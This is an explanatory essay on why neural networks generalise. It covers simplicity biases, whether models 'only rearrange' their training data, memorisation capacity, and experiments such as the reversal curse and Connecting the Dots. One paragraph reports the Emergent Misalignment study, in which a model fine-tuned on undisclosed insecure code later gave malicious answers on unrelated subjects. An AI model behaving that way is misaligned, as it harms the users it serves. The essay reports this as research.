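A network can have far more parameters than there are training examples, and training can reach more than a small part of what the network could represent. If it could reach only a small part, training error would be close to true error. In the second row, the true error was bound to be high because nobody can predict random labels, but the training error was close to zero. Fitting the data perfectly is therefore no sign that a network has found anything that will carry over to new cases. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual methods for trading fit for simplicity, and on the original labels the networks did only slightly worse.

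This is called benign interpolation: a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well. Bounds on the gap between training error and true error cannot explain it when labels are noisy. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, so that every function has a true error of at least 10 per cent. A network with no training error then has a gap of at least 10 per cent, and more data will not close it. This does not contradict the theorems, because they apply only to simple classes of functions, and these networks predict well without meeting that condition.

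### The bias of an untrained network

If training data and capacity do not account for the difference, the network may be biased towards some functions from the start. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to measure. Their functions take seven bits and return one bit, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions. A network trained on 64 of the inputs has to predict the outputs for the other 64, and 2⁶⁴ functions fit its training set.

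In one experiment, researchers set the parameters of an untrained network at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequencies amount to a prior over functions that is far from uniform. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how much a standard compression method could shorten the string of its 128 outputs. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K.

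Such a correlation would not show that the bias toward simple functions makes networks predict well. Researchers therefore varied the bias, using a type of network in which drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution weakens it. After both networks were trained to fit the training data perfectly, the strongly biased one made far fewer errors on new data than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

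The size of the effect is surprising, because the weakly biased network still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. The effect is this large because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. A prior that falls as 2^−K cancels this growth exactly, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. With a slightly weaker preference for simplicity, complex functions are more probable in total because there are so many more of them.

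Widening the distribution might have changed how training proceeds as well as changing the prior. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), provides evidence against this. It compares the functions that training finds with those expected from taking the prior and discarding every function that doesn't fit the data. The two distributions over functions are close, so in this small system training does little more than condition the prior on the data.

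This is good evidence that a network has a bias that doesn't come from its data, and that the strength of the bias matters. But the measure of complexity depends on the order of the 128 inputs, and some functions that count as simple would count as complex in a different order. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results, though each depends on some choice of how to describe the functions. The experiment also shows that the bias helped only when the target was simple.

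### Whether simplicity explains the success

This bias can explain why networks succeed in practice only if real data are simple in a matching sense. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they are, based on compressing the labels of real datasets with trained networks. They think data and networks share a low-complexity structure, which is why one type of model works across many domains. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the finding, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and note that an argument from past success leads back to the problem of learning a bias from experience.

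Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the form of several explanations of benign interpolation, which all follow the same steps. Proponents first argue that, among the functions that fit the data perfectly, training favours those with some mathematical property, such as smoothness, small parameters or a short description. They then call this property simplicity and assume that simplicity is good for prediction. In the older theory, a theorem connected the simplicity of a *class* of functions with a small gap between training and test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single fitted function, and they think the use of the word "simplicity" has obscured the lack of one.

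Andrew Gordon Wilson defends the standard accounts in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025). According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, he holds that benign interpolation requires only a flexible space of functions, a demand that the functions fit the data, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. He supports this with a bound that penalises each function according to the length of its shortest program.

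The easiest bound of this kind to state concerns functions that fit all n training examples. Fix a description language before seeing the data. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits them and has a description of K bits has a true error of at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function of 1,000 bits that fits them all has an error of at most 7 per cent. For a function of 20,000 bits the formula gives 139 per cent, which rules out no error rate. The bound also separates the two rows of Zhang's table. A function that reproduces random labels has to contain them, so its description is almost certainly too long for the bound to limit its error, whereas a function that fits real labels may be much shorter.

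So a theorem can connect the description length of a single function with its error, and Wilson is right that a huge class and a perfect fit do not rule out a guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss close relatives of this bound and accept that some give informative numbers. They reply that such bounds depend on a prior, and are tight only when the functions that fit are short under it. The formula supports this, since its proof works for every language fixed in advance, including one in which f₂ is short and the straight line is long. The evidence for the function is that a code fixed beforehand gave short descriptions to only a few functions, including this one, and that it then fitted thousands of examples, which would be a remarkable coincidence if its error were high. This gives a reason to trust a particular network once we have found a short description of what it computes, but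 it doesn't explain why photographs and texts should have short descriptions in the language that networks favour.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill that gap. They find the assumption that the world as a whole is simple too sweeping to explain anything. They also consider that the people who collect and clean datasets may introduce some of the regularity, or that the simplicity assumption may hold only locally. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of a common type of network is close to optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Batterman and Woodward likewise trace the success of networks on photographs to particular statistical regularities in the pictures. Their kind of explanation rests on a fact about images, much as Norton's gemmologist relies on a fact about gems, and it doesn't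 depend on calling the regularities simple.

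## What "only rearranging the training data" could mean

Many people think a trained model only rearranges its training data and doesn't generalise. If they are right, the model might seem to need no inductive bias, because it never goes beyond the cases in that data.

The best-known statement of this view is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They wrote that it does this according to how likely the forms are to combine, without any reference to meaning. The claim about meaning is separate, since a system could generalise well without understanding anything, and it matters more to Bender. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she agrees that people reuse phrases they have heard, but says they do so because the phrases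 are meaningful to them.

In a 2023 *New Yorker* article, Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and software fills in what is missing when displaying the picture. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), which is about copyright, accepts the comparison but adds that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) instead compares training to making orange juice concentrate. If we think of everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written, training removes the randomness, and the model later adds new randomness to produce another sample. This comparison already involves induction, because what people did write does not entail what else they could have written.

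These descriptions combine at least four claims, which need different evidence.

| Sense | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Every output appears in the training data, exactly or nearly | An output with no close match there |
| Stitching | Every output consists of pieces of a stated size from the training data, joined by a stated rule | A new piece, or a combination that the rule does not produce |
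| Interpolating | The model succeeds only on inputs that lie between training inputs | Success on an input that does not |
| Weighting | Every output is a sum over the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input | An output that differs from the sum |

### Copying

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as its null hypothesis that a language model is a "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. One new sentence refutes the strict version of this hypothesis, and language models produce new sentences constantly. But they can also reproduce long passages from their training data, so researchers try to measure how much the models copy.

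The usual test for memorisation gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests have found memorisation to be more common than researchers had believed, and that it increases with model size. Removing repeated passages from the training data reduces it. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, although the models they tested had not memorised most books. Models can also assemble a memorised passage from several slightly different versions of it, which Shilov and colleagues call "mosaic memory".

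A word-for-word match does not prove that a model memorised the passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would produce the same digits without having seen them. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for what one can predict from general regularities, and define the unintended memorisation of a passage x as

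H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length in bits of the shortest encoding of x, given the models listed. In practice they estimate it from the probabilities the models assign. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻³⁰, the trained model has memorised about 70 bits of it. If both can work out the answer equally well, it has memorised nothing.

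To find out how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained language models on random sequences. These have no regularities to learn, so a model can shorten their encoding only by memorising them. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with another family of small models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. It notes that these maxima are amounts the models did store, not upper limits on what they could store.

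Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Even at one bit per token, the text would be 520 times too large to fit. If the model could use all 32 bits in which a computer stores each parameter, it would still have only one bit for every 59 tokens. So it cannot have stored all of its training data, although 28.8 billion bits is enough for the text of several thousand novels.

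Image generators also copy less as their training sets grow. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sorted generated images by their distance from the training images and from one another. With little data, most outputs were copies. As the data began to exceed the model's capacity, some outputs matched no training image but appeared repeatedly. With more data still, most outputs were new and did not repeat. Larger networks needed more data to reach this stage.

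Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to learn general patterns. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute this order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They invented a language with 60 tokens in six categories, in which every six-token string follows one of two patterns. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits for someone who knows only the tokens, but 20.9 bits for someone who also knows the grammar. A model that encodes a training string in fewer than 20.9 bits must have memorised something about that string.

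Early in training, the models encoded both training strings and unseen grammatical strings in fewer and fewer bits, approaching 20.9 for both. Later, the larger models used fewer bits for training strings but more for unseen ones, so they were memorising at the expense of generalising. The two findings may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues followed models through training on a fixed amount.

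Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's training data can test for memorisation by slightly changing the prompt. Performance should drop sharply if the model has memorised the answer, but gradually if it has learned a general method. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight programming models this way on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity to small changes reached 0.8 on one set of problems, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most. On Defects4J, a set of software bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data, sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tasks. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean a model never learned the relevant pattern, so low sensitivity is stronger evidence against memorisation than high sensitivity is for it.

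### Stitching

If the pieces are small enough, all writing is a rearrangement of earlier writing. All English books, for example, rearrange the same 26 letters. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can form about 10⁹⁴ different passages of 20 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of these. Calling a model's output a rearrangement of tokens does not explain why the model produced a sensible passage. To be informative, the claim has to specify the size of the pieces and the rule for joining them.

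Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli specified both in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2024). To train a diffusion model, people add random noise to pictures and adjust a network until it can estimate the originals. The trained model then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Suppose the network could learn any function at all. Given a noisy picture z, the estimate with the lowest average squared error on the training set is a weighted average of all the training pictures xᵢ, where the weight of each is proportional to

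exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖z − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two pictures and σ is the amount of noise. When σ is large, many pictures have similar weights. As σ decreases, nearly all the weight goes to the closest picture, and the process ends with a copy of it. So a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would only copy, and real models produce new pictures because something prevents them from learning it perfectly.

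Kamb and Ganguli identify two restrictions in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The network estimates each pixel from a limited neighbourhood, and it uses the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli work out the best estimate under these restrictions. For each pixel, they compare its neighbourhood with every patch of the same size, anywhere in any training picture, and average the patches' central pixels, giving closer matches more weight. Different parts of the new picture can therefore follow different training pictures.

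For example, this can produce something new from a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. With neighbourhoods of three by three pixels, each pixel ends up black if most of its neighbourhood is black, and white otherwise. A picture with a black left half and a white right half is stable under this rule, although neither training picture contains a boundary between black and white. A black pixel next to the boundary has six black pixels in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and three white ones, so it stays black.

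The theory predicts the pictures that trained networks produce without using a trained network itself. Kamb and Ganguli started the theory and the networks from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. For small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, the median r² (the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for) was above 0.9. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw clothes with an extra sleeve or people with too many fingers. The neighbourhoods used in the last stages are too small to control the total number of sleeves or fingers.

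The theory works less well for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For these networks the median r² was about 0.77 on small photographs, and they produced more coherent objects than the theory predicted. Kamb and Ganguli also chose the neighbourhood sizes by measuring trained networks, so they did not derive everything from the training set. The theory is also about pictures, and to apply it to language models, someone would first have to find a comparable restriction on how those models combine text.

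This is the best case for saying that a model only rearranges its training data, since it identifies the pieces and the rule for joining them, and makes accurate predictions. But the restrictions that make the pictures new come from the design of the network, and without them the network would copy its training data. A network with larger neighbourhoods, or with a different rule for each part of the picture, would make different mosaics from the same data. The rule for joining the pieces is therefore an inductive bias.

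### Interpolating

Software that fills in a JPEG's missing pixels from their neighbours is interpolating, and people often say that neural networks do the same with their training data. By one precise definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a flat surface, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. For the toy model's inputs of 1, 2 and 3, it runs from 1 to 3, so 2.5 is interpolation and 4 is extrapolation.

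*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun, 2021) argues that new inputs almost never lie in the hull when each input consists of many numbers. To be in the hull, an input must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values for each of its numbers. If there are 1,000 training examples and the numbers are all independent, a new input falls within this range for any one number with probability 999/1,001. Under the same assumptions, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 numbers, falls within the range for all of them with a probability of about two in a billion.

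Real pixels are not independent, but a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues use shows how fast the number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall in the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100, this is 11 trillion. They also found that new images usually fell outside the hull in standard sets of digits and photographs, and in the internal representations that trained networks form of them.

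On this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false, but that reveals little about what they have learned. A program that only finds the nearest training picture and repeats its label also labels pictures outside the hull.

Whether a point is in the hull also depends on how we describe it. Suppose we record each toy input with its square, so that the examples become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the new input 2.5 becomes (2.5, 6.25). All these points lie on a curve that always bends the same way, so none of them is a weighted average of the others. Predicting at 2.5 now counts as extrapolation, even though we calculated everything we added from the original inputs.

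Interpolation, like extrapolation, goes beyond what the training data entail. The functions f(x) = 2x and g(x) disagree between the training inputs as well as beyond them. At x = 2.5, f gives 5 and g gives 4.625.

Some people mean something looser. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, describes deep learning as interpolation along a curved surface that contains the data. This avoids the objection about the hull, but many surfaces pass through any finite set of points, so a learner has to select one before it can interpolate.

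### Weighting stored examples

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and makes each prediction by adding up their contributions, which are larger for examples more similar to the new input. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

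Domingos's argument follows the effect of each step. A change in the parameters that corrects the output for a training example xᵢ also changes the output for a new input x. The size of this side effect depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. We can measure this by K(x, xᵢ), the rate at which each output changes with a parameter, multiplied together and summed over all parameters. Adding up the effects of all the steps gives

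final output for x = untrained output for x + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The coefficient aᵢ reflects how large the error on example i was during training, and K is an average over all of training. The formula becomes exact as the steps become very small.

For the toy model f(x) = wx, the output changes with w at the rate x, so K(x, xᵢ) is x times xᵢ. If w starts at 1 and training minimises the squared error, the coefficients for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1/14, 2/14 and 3/14. For the input 4, the untrained model gives 4 and the examples add 4, for a total of 8.

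Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their training examples and use them directly to make predictions. Critics answer that his formula does not describe an ordinary kernel machine, whose coefficients are the same for every new input. In a deep network, the similarity of two inputs changes during training, so the coefficients also depend on the new input. Domingos acknowledges this difference. Calculating the coefficients requires the network's parameters at every stage of training, so a list of examples with fixed weights is not enough. In certain extremely wide networks, the similarities do stay nearly constant, and his description is much more literally true of those networks.

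The formula also does not justify the word "only". It follows from calculus, so it holds whether or not a network generalises. It applies equally to the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels and to those that learned the real ones, so it cannot be evidence that a network has failed to generalise.

The similarity measure raises a more basic issue, because it comes from the form of the model. Compare wx with another model that also has one parameter,

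w × (x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/2).

The two models give the same outputs for inputs 1, 2 and 3 at every step, so they reach w = 2 in the same way and have the same coefficients. But input 4's similarity to each example is different in the second model.

| Source of contribution | Coefficient | Similarity to 4 under wx | Contribution | Similarity to 4 under the other model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
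| Untrained model | | | 4 | | 7 |
| Input 1 | 1/14 | 4 | 4/14 | 7 | 7/14 |
| Input 2 | 2/14 | 8 | 16/14 | 14 | 28/14 |
| Input 3 | 3/14 | 12 | 36/14 | 21 | 63/14 |
| Prediction for 4 | | | 8 | | 14 |

The second model has learned the cubic g(x). Nothing in the training file favours one similarity measure over the other, so whoever chose the model supplied an inductive bias. Even if a network only weights its stored examples, then, it uses something besides the examples. The similarity measure also matters in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, where a diffusion model copies if it compares whole pictures but produces new pictures from the same training set if it compares patches.

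### Pietsch on induction in language models

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch rejects the claim that language models only rearrange their training data. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, he argues that they infer general laws about which words follow which, and so can produce meaningful text that appears nowhere in that data. Calculating the next word's probabilities from a trained model is deductive, he says, but the whole process from training text to prediction is inductive.

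He thinks the models use variational induction, which learns from differences between cases instead of counting repetitions. Its main tool is the method of difference. If two cases differ in one circumstance and the result also differs, that circumstance is relevant, provided nothing else that matters has changed. People use this method when they flip switches one at a time to find out which light each one controls.

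Pietsch's example for language is a training set of four sentences. In the first, the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". The second has "token" in place of "word" and still ends in "Hund", which suggests this change is irrelevant. In the third, "German" becomes "French" and the ending becomes "chien". In the fourth, "dog" becomes "cat" and the ending becomes "Katze". Pietsch argues that a model that misses one of these relationships will predict some of the endings wrongly, so training will correct it. As further evidence, he notes that developers look for varied text and usually delete repeated sentences, which would make little sense if the models learned by counting repetitions.

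Low error on the four sentences does not establish this, because a table listing them would also predict every ending correctly. The results on storage capacity support Pietsch, since a model with one bit for every 520 tokens cannot store such a table for its whole corpus and has to use regularities that many sentences share. These need not be the ones Pietsch describes, and finding out which ones a model has learned requires experiments on the model.

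Buchholz and Raidl argue that neural networks learn in a way closer to Popper's account, by refuting hypotheses and preferring simple ones. Pietsch replies that training makes many small changes to one model, whereas Popper's scientists propose bold hypotheses and discard those that fail. He also holds that this kind of induction needs no assumptions about its subject matter. Developers make assumptions about the number and size of a network's layers, but he thinks these concern the inference process, not language.

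Pietsch's own account of underdetermination makes this hard to maintain. Suppose the training set contains only two sentences. One says that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", and the other that the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat". The sentences differ in three places before the last word, and nothing in them shows which differences matter. Pietsch says that a network with narrow layers has to compress what it learns, which leads it to a simple solution. But which solution it reaches affects what it predicts. If a network attributed the change in the last word to the difference between "word" and "token", it would predict "chat" when completing a sentence about how the English *token* "dog" translates to German.

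## Experiments on what models conclude from their data

Researchers can find out what a model has learned by training it on examples that don't settle a question and then testing how it answers. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) treats the possibility of several rules fitting the same observations as characteristic of induction. One of its examples is the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, …, whose general term could be (−1)ⁿ or cos(nπ). These formulas agree at every whole number, so no term of the sequence could show which one a model had learned. To be informative, a test has to use rules that agree on the training data but give different answers for some other input.

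### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built such a test from English grammar. To turn "the newts do see my yak" into a question, a speaker moves "do" to the front. One rule that describes this moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, so it depends on how the sentence is built. Another moves whichever auxiliary comes first, so it depends only on word order. The two disagree about "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle":

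- Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they all learn the one based on structure, so they must be born with a preference for such rules. Critics dispute how rare such sentences are.

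McCoy and colleagues left every question of the revealing kind out of the training set, so the examples entailed neither rule. They then gave the trained networks the missing kind of sentence and recorded which auxiliary came first in the output. The networks were recurrent, which means they read one word at a time and update an internal state after each. Each network used one of three designs for the update (SRN, GRU or LSTM). Some also had attention, which let them look back at earlier states, chosen by position or content. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, as the median of 100 networks of each type.

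| Update | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These design choices changed which rule the networks followed, though none has an obvious connection with English grammar. Chance also mattered, since the share ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 among SRNs with content-based attention that differed only in their starting values and the order of their examples.

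In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Every recurrent design that learned this task followed the nearest noun. This included the designs that had preferred the main auxiliary in the earlier task, so they did not have a general preference for structure.

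Only one model favoured the structural rule in both tasks, with scores of 0.99 and 0.94. McCoy and colleagues had given it the correct parse tree of each sentence, a diagram of which words belong together, and its calculations followed the tree's branches. With trees of the wrong shape, the scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. An ordinary network did not favour the structural rule even when brackets in the text marked the correct groups. But when the training set included examples that showed which rule was right, a tree-based network and an ordinary one could both learn either rule. So the tree affected which rule the network learned only when the data left the choice open.

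These were small networks trained from scratch, and later work found another source for the preference. A 2022 paper by Mueller and colleagues, cited in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), reports that pre-training, an earlier round of training on other text, gives networks of this general kind a bias towards structural rules. The bias then comes from the earlier text, but that text does not entail that the new task follows a structural rule, just as fifty conjunctions in a row did not entail that the fifty-first target was a conjunction.

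### Suspicious coincidences

Examples can favour one of the rules that fit them if we know how they were chosen. Suppose a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 by an unknown rule, and the first three are 2, 16 and 4. The rule could be powers of 2 or even numbers, but most people prefer powers of 2, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if three even numbers were all powers of 2.

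Bayesian models of this judgement assume that the program picks at random from the numbers that satisfy its rule. There are 7 powers of 2 up to 100 (including 1) and 50 even numbers, so a number such as 16 has a probability of 1/7 if the rule is "powers of 2" and 1/50 if it is "even numbers". This favours "powers of 2" by a factor of about 7. After three such numbers, the factor is (50/7)³, or about 364. Neither hypothesis entails which numbers will appear, so Popper's point that evidence cannot separate two hypotheses that both entail it does not apply.

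The factor depends on the assumption that the program picked the numbers at random. If someone else had chosen 2, 16 and 4 and the program had only confirmed that they satisfied its rule, that confirmation would have been certain under both hypotheses, and the factor would be 1. The three numbers are the same in both cases, and even with random picking they do not entail that the rule is powers of 2.

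Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether language models share the human preference for the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples. They used 146 sets of numbers, for which human answers already existed, and 181 sets of cities, such as Frankfurt and Marseille, which could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere. For each set, they asked a model which other numbers or cities belonged, and checked how well its answers matched the narrowest hypothesis.

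People's answers matched the narrowest hypothesis better as the number of examples grew. The models mostly did not show this pattern when asked a plain question. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 85 per cent of the questions about numbers, compared with 24 per cent for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then added the relevant properties to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2, and GPT-4o answered the number questions much as people do. It could already answer direct questions about these properties almost perfectly, so it had not lacked the knowledge before. Two worked examples that reasoned about properties had a similar effect. The list of properties seems to have worked like a hypothesis class, leaving fewer rules to test against the examples.

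The other four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5) gave less consistent results. GPT-4o was the strongest model in the study but is now well behind the leading ones. Prompts that encouraged it to consider hypotheses helped, so models that reason at length before answering may not need such prompts. The study did not test any models of that kind.

### A cause that no example states

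In those experiments the examples were in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) instead spread them across training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small new dataset. The dataset consisted of statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various well-known cities. They did not state in any document which city City 50337 was. They used only well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so that the model could not guess the answer from a nearby city, and added noise to the distances.

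City 50337 was the code name for Paris, and four other code names stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When the researchers asked for the real name of a coded city, with none of the distances in the prompt, the fine-tuned models gave the right one 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use the city's identity to answer a question about which food people commonly eat there. With foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57 per cent.

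Whether the documents entail that City 50337 is Paris depends on how we read them. If we read them only as a record of text, they entail just that certain strings occurred, but if we read them as assertions, they come close to entailing that the city is Paris. Exact distances from three known places fix a single point on a globe, unless the three lie on one great circle, so exact and true statements together with a map would entail the city's position. Noisy distances narrow the position to a region only if we know how large the errors can be. Paris also has suburbs, so we must assume that the code stands for a famous city. These premises are modest, but the documents do not contain them.

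The other tasks in the study stand in different relations to their data.

| Task | Training examples | Conclusion | Whether the examples and earlier knowledge entail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Noisy distances to known cities | City 50337 is Paris | Nearly, given limits on the noise and a list of candidates |
| Coins | Single tosses | The coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time | No |
| Functions | Inputs from −99 to 98, with outputs | The function adds 14 | Only for the inputs in the examples |
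| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are even or odd | The first hidden value is 1 | Yes, given enough sums |

The parity task is a deductive puzzle. Suppose one document says that X1 + X2 is odd, another that X2 + X3 is even, and a third that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. The first and third entail that X3 is 0. The second then entails that X2 is also 0, so X1 is 1. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent.

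In the coin task, by contrast, the training data do not entail the answer, because a coin with a bias of 0.7 and one with a bias of 0.8 can both produce any sequence of tosses. Telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so a model has to combine many documents. The models' stated estimates were poor in absolute terms, but models trained on the more biased coin gave a higher probability to the larger figure. The researchers could tell from this which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

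In the functions experiment, training included about 13 examples for each permitted input, so a table of inputs and outputs would have been enough to do well in training. The models could nevertheless write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, though they struggled with more complicated ones. A correct definition also covers inputs beyond 98, for which there were no training examples.

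None of these answers was a copy of a sentence in the new documents. But performance was unreliable and depended on how the researchers phrased the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The researchers repeated only the parity task with another model, Llama 3. They built each dataset around a few hidden facts, whereas ordinary training text would mix such hints with much irrelevant material.

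In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This behaviour largely disappeared when the user in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for teaching. The original examples do not entail malice on other subjects, because an assistant that writes unsafe code but is otherwise harmless would also fit them. As with the powers of 2, what the examples suggest depends on why somebody would produce them.

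### Conclusions that follow but that models miss

A model can also fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its training data. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind. For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases that kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

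| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts that started with a name, the researchers also checked how probable the correct name was when the question gave the description. It was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Trying other model sizes did not help, nor did training on a larger dataset or including other facts in both orders.

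They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4's later training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the gap too.

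Berglund and colleagues describe the result as a failure of logical deduction in training, but call this a simplification, because training teaches models to predict what people write, not what is true. "B is A" follows from "A is B" only if we read the data as assertions, since a record that people wrote one sentence does not entail that anyone will write the other. But people often state a fact in both orders, so the sentence "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear. A model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of the reversed sentence, so the models failed at induction as well as deduction.

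When "A is B" was in the prompt, the same kind of model could work out "B is A", so the models did not lack the ability to reverse a sentence. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from the same facts in fine-tuning data. The researchers could narrow the gap by putting the facts in a prompt, having a model draw inferences from them, and adding those inferences to the training set.

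However, putting evidence in the prompt does not always work better than fine-tuning on it. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and allowed no written reasoning. The model failed at the city, coin and parity tasks, which it had partly learned through fine-tuning. Those tasks require combining many weak or partial clues, whereas the reversal only requires restating one sentence in the opposite order.

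How a model is trained affects whether it shows the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare even in a corpus of that size. They reduced it by also training on each text backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

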